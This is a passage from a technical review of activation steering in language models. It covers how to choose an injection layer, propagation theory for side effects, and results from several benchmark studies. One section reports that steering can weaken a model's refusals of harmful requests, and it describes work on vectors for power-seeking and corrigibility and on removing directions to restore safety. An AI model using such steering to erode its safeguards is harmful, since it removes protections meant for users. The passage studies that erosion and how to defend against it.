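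The gap is understandable because the theory of Schoenholz and colleagues and its later extensions to transformers average over random weights. They can therefore predict the size of a typical change but not whether it favours the wanted answer. $\lambda$ has the same limitation because it averages over random directions.

The Jacobian framework does suggest a more specific prediction. Let $m$ be the log-odds of the wanted answer, $\hat v_\ell$ the steering direction scaled to length one, and $\rho$ the relative strength. For small edits,

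$$\Delta m\approx\rho\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\;\nabla_{h_\ell}m\cdot\hat v_\ell.$$

One backward pass gives the gradient at every layer, so this method takes little more compute than the logit lens. It also includes the later blocks, which the logit lens skips, and it uses the actual vector and adjusts for activation length, which $\lambda$ does not. The Jacobian column of the table above shows its results for the toy network. None of the layer predictors described here uses it. However, a layer on an activation plateau could look insensitive and still respond well to a stronger edit.

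### A practical procedure

For now, the evidence supports using predictors to decide where to search first, and steering experiments to decide where to steer.

1. Choose a test that matches the intended use. If the model will write free text, score free text and reject incoherent answers. Multiple-choice tests are cheaper, but nobody knows in advance whether their best layer will carry over.

2. Compute a vector at every layer and record the typical activation length there, leaving out the first token. Set strengths relative to this length. Values between 0.1 and 0.35 have worked in several models, but the safe limit varies with the model, layer and vector.

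3. Make a shortlist of layers. For one-token answers, start with the layers where the logit lens is most accurate and include the one just below the top. For open-ended behaviour, start with the best-aligned layers and add a few between one third and two thirds of the depth. If alignment in the prompt and alignment in the answer disagree, search all layers. It is unclear how well either shortlist works for tasks between these two types, such as short factual explanations.

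4. Test a few strengths in both directions at each shortlisted layer, then search more finely around the best one. Raj's two-stage search takes 136 settings in a 32-layer model instead of 256. A first pass with weak vectors can overlook a layer that responds only above a threshold, so it should include at least one fairly strong setting.

5. Repeat the best setting on new and reworded prompts, and compare it with a random vector of the same length. Rebuild the vector from reworded examples as well. If the best layer moves a long way, choose one that works reasonably well in every version. This protects against the variations tested, but users may phrase their requests in ways that the test did not cover.

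6. Consider a separate layer for each prompt only if the best layers differ widely and a sweep over hundreds of prompts is affordable. The reported gains over a good fixed layer are modest, and how large they would be for long answers remains uncertain.

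## What does propagation analysis predict about side effects?

Researchers usually choose the layer where steering has the largest intended effect. Steering there may also make the model ramble, lower its accuracy on unrelated questions or weaken its safeguards. The ideas about perturbations developed so far suggest four predictions about when these side effects occur.

Steering at an early layer should cause more side effects than steering at a late one. A vector added after layer 4 of a 32-layer model changes the input of 28 blocks, and attention in each block can carry the change to later tokens. After layer 24, only eight blocks remain, so the vector can affect fewer unrelated computations.

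Steering along a high-gain direction should also change much besides the intended behaviour, because that behaviour usually depends on only a small part of the total change.

An edit that stays inside an activation plateau should have few side effects, but it should also have little effect on the target behaviour. If later layers dampen the edit, they reduce its intended effect as well as its side effects.

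Finally, very strong edits should erase the output's dependence on the prompt, and with it every ability that requires reading the prompt.

### The cost of a small edit

For weak steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues directly calculate how much it worsens the model's predictions, as measured by cross-entropy. This is the usual training loss, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the token that comes next. In their simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, where $M(z)$ measures how strongly the concept favours token $z$, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

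Let $p_j(z)$ be the unsteered probability of token $z$ in context $j$, and let $Z_j(\alpha)=\sum_z p_j(z)e^{\alpha M(z)}$ be the rescaling factor. The steered log-probability is

$$\log p_j(z)+\alpha M(z)-\log Z_j(\alpha).$$

Now suppose the model is perfectly trained, so that the real next tokens also occur with frequencies $p_j(z)$. Averaging over them gives the increase in loss for this context:

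$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}_j(\alpha)=\log Z_j(\alpha)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_j[M].$$

For small $\alpha$, $\log Z_j(\alpha)$ is $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_j[M]+\tfrac12\alpha^2\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ plus smaller terms. The linear parts cancel. With $\pi_j$ the frequency of context $j$, the total is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)+o(\alpha^2).$$

The change in loss from steering has no linear term because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss. Steering makes some of the words that actually occur more likely and others less likely, and these effects cancel to first order.

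The variance appears because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Steering therefore changes the next-token probabilities only where the plausible next tokens have different values of $M$. After "2 + 2 =", one token has nearly all the probability, so the variance is close to zero and a weak edit barely changes the probabilities.

In the earlier example with "ecstatic", "happy" and "the", the variance of $M$ without steering is 0.41, so the loss should rise by about $0.20\,\alpha^2$.

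| $\alpha$ | Quadratic formula | Exact increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.7 |

The formula is accurate only for weak steering. At large $\alpha$, the loss in the simplified model keeps growing in proportion to $\alpha$.

Perfect training matters for the result. If the model's own probabilities $q_j$ differ from the true frequencies $p_j$, the same calculation leaves a linear term,

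$$\alpha\sum_j\pi_j\big(\mathbb{E}_{q_j}[M]-\mathbb{E}_{p_j}[M]\big).$$

A model that produces cheerful words less often than they appear in real text would predict that text better if steered slightly towards joy. Chat models could easily have this kind of mismatch, since their later training no longer aims to match ordinary text. The theorem also concerns average loss on the training data, so it doesn't imply that performance falls on every task.

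Propagation matters once we move from the simplified model to a real network. A small edit changes the logits by $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the injection layer to the logits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions is then about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Jv)$, with the variance taken over next tokens. This approximation holds even for a badly trained model. Azizi and colleagues used the same quantity to find the sharpest directions, and it makes the prediction about high-gain directions more precise. A direction has large side effects if, on text unrelated to the target, later layers turn it into large differences between the logits of plausible next words.

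### What happened in real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured the loss of their eleven models on a million tokens of web text while steering towards the same twelve concepts. Loss as a function of steering strength $\alpha$ was U-shaped around $\alpha=0$ and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths.

The U-shape is modest evidence for the theorem, since almost any smooth curve looks quadratic close to its minimum. Comparing the measured curvature with the predicted variance in the real models would be a stricter test. The levelling-off is more informative because it contradicts the unlimited growth in the simplified model and fits the prediction about very strong edits. Once the logits approach a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt, the model makes the same poor prediction for every prompt, and more steering can't make that prediction much worse.

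Accuracy on MMLU also fell as steering towards "evil" grew stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, weak steering towards this concept first produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model wrongly counted as evil. This may be the same pattern as in the three-word example, where "happy" rose before "ecstatic". Steering that is too weak to produce the intended concept can therefore still produce a neighbouring one.

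### Does early steering disturb unrelated prompts more?

Billa measured collateral change by steering Gemma-2-2B on 50 prompts unrelated to the target and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered predictions. Steering efficiency is the rise in the target's probability divided by this divergence. The table compares the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy with layer 13, the middle of the model. The divergence column comes from dividing the rise by the efficiency.

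| Task | Layer | Rise in target probability | Efficiency | Divergence on unrelated prompts | Efficiency at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 | 0.157 | 1.31 | 0.12 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 0.239 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.094 |
| Word changes | 24 | 0.386 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 24 | 0.191 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Geography | 25 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.000 |

(The effects vary between Billa's experiments, so these rises differ from those in the earlier comparison of layer-selection methods.)

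For sequences, the efficiency at layer 13 is 0.000 because steering there didn't raise the target's probability. It would be zero however much the unrelated prompts changed, so the contrast between 1.31 and 0.000 is weaker support than it appears for the idea that early edits spread more.

Arithmetic is the only task with enough figures to estimate divergence at both layers. The target's probability rose by 0.006 at layer 13, which implies a divergence of about 0.06, compared with 0.29 at layer 23. The earlier edit therefore disturbed unrelated prompts less, the opposite of the prediction. It was still the worse edit, because it barely raised the target's probability. Each layer had its own vector, so the difference could be due to a shorter vector at layer 13.

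Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a vector's length was strongly correlated with its divergence on unrelated prompts (rank correlation 0.96). Among the ten vectors whose lengths Billa lists, the seven longest vary sixfold in divergence, but dividing by squared length reduces the spread to a factor of 1.7. This is roughly what the quadratic formula predicts, although the three shorter vectors caused more divergence than their length would suggest.

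The same formula shows why weak vectors can look efficient without being useful. If doubling the strength doubles the target effect and quadruples the divergence, it halves the efficiency. The vector for odd and even numbers had an efficiency of 3.4, about the same as the 3.3 for the Europe and Asia vector, but it raised its target by only 0.006, while the Europe and Asia vector raised its target by 0.198. Comparing the divergence of two layers at the same target effect would avoid this problem.

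Raj's comparison of layers at equal relative strength doesn't support the prediction either, since side effects peaked at 42% of depth rather than at the earliest layer tested. An earlier edit passes through more layers, which can spread it or dampen it.

### How large are side effects in practice?

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemma-2 chat models on up to 500 concepts using *SteerScope*, a benchmark that covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and 15 measurements. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Any activation-steering method that had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt also caused larger side effects on average.

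The table shows Gemma-2-2B's results in English before the slash and its average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after it. All scores run from 0 to 2. Relevance measures whether the answer addresses the request.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Learned vectors at all layers, with strength set per token | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
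| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

With the learned vectors, answers stayed fluent but became much less relevant to the request. This is a mild version of what the theory predicts for very strong edits, though steering toward an unrelated concept can also make a readable answer less relevant.

The difference-of-means vector had the same intended effect in the other languages but more than twice the side effects. The vector was the same, so the extra damage must depend on how the model processes it in those languages. Perhaps the later layers amplify it more. The model may also have less margin for error in Korean than in English, so an equal disturbance does more harm.

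*SteerScope* doesn't test the effect of depth, because every method that steers at a single layer uses layer 20 in both models. That layer is 77% of the way up the smaller model and 48% of the way up the larger one, so relative depth and model size change together.

Side effects can be beneficial as well as harmful. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of how steering affects several aspects of safety, counted 990 off-target changes across three models and five methods: 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total squared change, so a typical harmful change was nearly twice as large as a typical beneficial one.

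Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains. A purely quadratic effect on the scores could not explain this, because it would be the same for $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. The improvements require a linear term, which benchmark scores can easily have, since the model isn't at the optimum for every benchmark.

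### Spreading or a mixed vector?

Steering can cause side effects in two ways. Even if the vector represents only the intended concept, later layers may use that concept in other computations. The vector may also contain a second concept, because the examples used to build it differed in more than one respect. For example, if answers that show initiative also tend to be longer, their average difference from other answers includes length as well as initiative.

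In a linear model of the later layers, the two parts simply add. Write the vector as $v=t+b\,s$, where $t$ is the intended concept, $s$ the accidental one and $b$ its amount. If $r$ is the direction at a later layer that indicates some other behaviour, the side effect per unit of steering strength is

$$r\cdot Jv=\underbrace{r\cdot Jt}_{\text{spreading}}+\underbrace{b\,(r\cdot Js)}_{\text{mixing}}.$$

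Yang and colleagues suspected entangled concepts because of the reversed effects in *SteerScope*. But both terms change sign when $v$ does, so reversing the vector can't separate them.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed map of side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge model score every answer on 67 behaviours, mostly on scales from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were linked. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths that kept the text coherent.

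Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control was small, but it suggests that side effects depend on the direction of a disturbance as well as its size. It also fits the prediction about plateaus, since a random disturbance must be unusually large to leave one.

About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples and initiative, or more terse. This is consistent with later layers turning many different vectors into the same few changes, as the low effective rank of trained Jacobians would suggest. It is also consistent with the vectors sharing an elaboration component because of how their examples were written.

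Similarity between steering vectors explained little about side effects. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict this difference.

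### Forecasting side effects with a propagation map

Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects by modelling the layers in between. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers above the injection point. They also trained a linear probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour $j$ there. The forecast for steering with vector $v_i$ is

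$$\hat M_{ij}=r_j\cdot Wv_i.$$

They tested the predictions on vectors whose side effects were not used in the fitting, and only for behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects.

| Prediction from | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
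| Steering vector and probe, without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector, map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Actual change in activations and probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Accounting for propagation with the map improved the forecast by 0.06 to 0.10, but most of the gap to the noise limit remained. When all 67 behaviours were included, even those the probes recognised poorly, the map made the forecast slightly worse in Gemma-3-12B.

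Replacing the map's prediction with the activation change measured during steering clearly helped only in Gemma-3-12B, so the main weakness was the probes. When Ong and colleagues fitted the readout directions to data from steered runs, the correlation for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activation change evidently contains much of the necessary information, but probes trained on ordinary text don't extract it well.

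For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the map gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant in any model. The map is also conceptually limited because a regression on ordinary text captures which activations occur together, while a Jacobian measures what an edit causes.

The behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, compared with 5% to 15% for the behaviour being steered. Some behaviours shift under almost any steering vector, so an analysis of high-gain input directions also needs to identify the outputs that change most easily.

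### The safety cost of steering

Steering towards an apparently harmless trait can make a model more willing to answer requests it should refuse. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to remove this side effect from the vector after building it. They studied three models, using vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness.

Removing the component of the steering vector that lies along the model's known refusal direction recovered only a small part of the lost safety on average. Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction poorly predicted its measured effect on refusal.

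Li and Kasneci then searched for a better direction $\hat r$ to remove:

$$v^*=v-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot v).$$

The search aimed to restore refusals of harmful requests. It had to keep the steered text close to what the original vector produced and could not increase refusals of harmless requests. Removing the resulting direction brought average safety close to the unsteered level in one model and above it in the other two. The new vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model.

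Removing more than one direction made the trade-off worse. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised the behaviour score by 1.10 points out of 10, and the vector with one direction removed raised it by 1.11. Removing two directions improved safety somewhat further but cut the effect to 0.49. With four or eight removed, the effect was about 0.95, and safety was no better than with one removed.

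In a linear model, removing one direction from the vector is always enough to remove one side effect, whatever its cause, so this result is not clear evidence that the vector had mixed two concepts. The side effect is $r\cdot Jv$, which equals $(J^\top r)\cdot v$, so removing the part of $v$ along $J^\top r$ brings it to zero, even if the vector held a pure concept that later layers spread into the safeguards. The survival of the intended effect is more informative, because it suggests that the behaviour and the safeguards respond to largely different parts of the vector.

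### An experiment that would separate the two causes

Telling spreading from mixing would require varying the vector and the injection layer separately. For example, the vector for initiative may also contain length. Pairs of long and short answers with the same content would give a direction for length alone, and subtracting it would give a cleaned vector. This direction should be built from separate examples, because a direction fitted to remove the side effect, like the one in the safety study, could remove effects of either spreading or mixing.

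The experimenter would then add both vectors at an early and a late layer, adjusting the strength each time so that initiative rises by the same amount. With made-up numbers, the side effect on some other behaviour might be:

| Injection layer | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Cleaning the vector removes 0.20 at either layer, which is the contribution of mixing. Moving either vector to the later layer removes 0.25, which is the spreading that depends on the extra layers. Better examples would help more if cleaning made most of the difference, and a later injection layer would help more if moving the edit did.

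The same direction can represent something different at another layer, so the experiment should include vectors extracted separately at each layer. It should also include random vectors of the same length, to show how much change any edit of that size would cause. None of the studies described here combined these comparisons. Ong and colleagues used a single injection layer per model for their main results, and Li and Kasneci changed the vector but not the layer.
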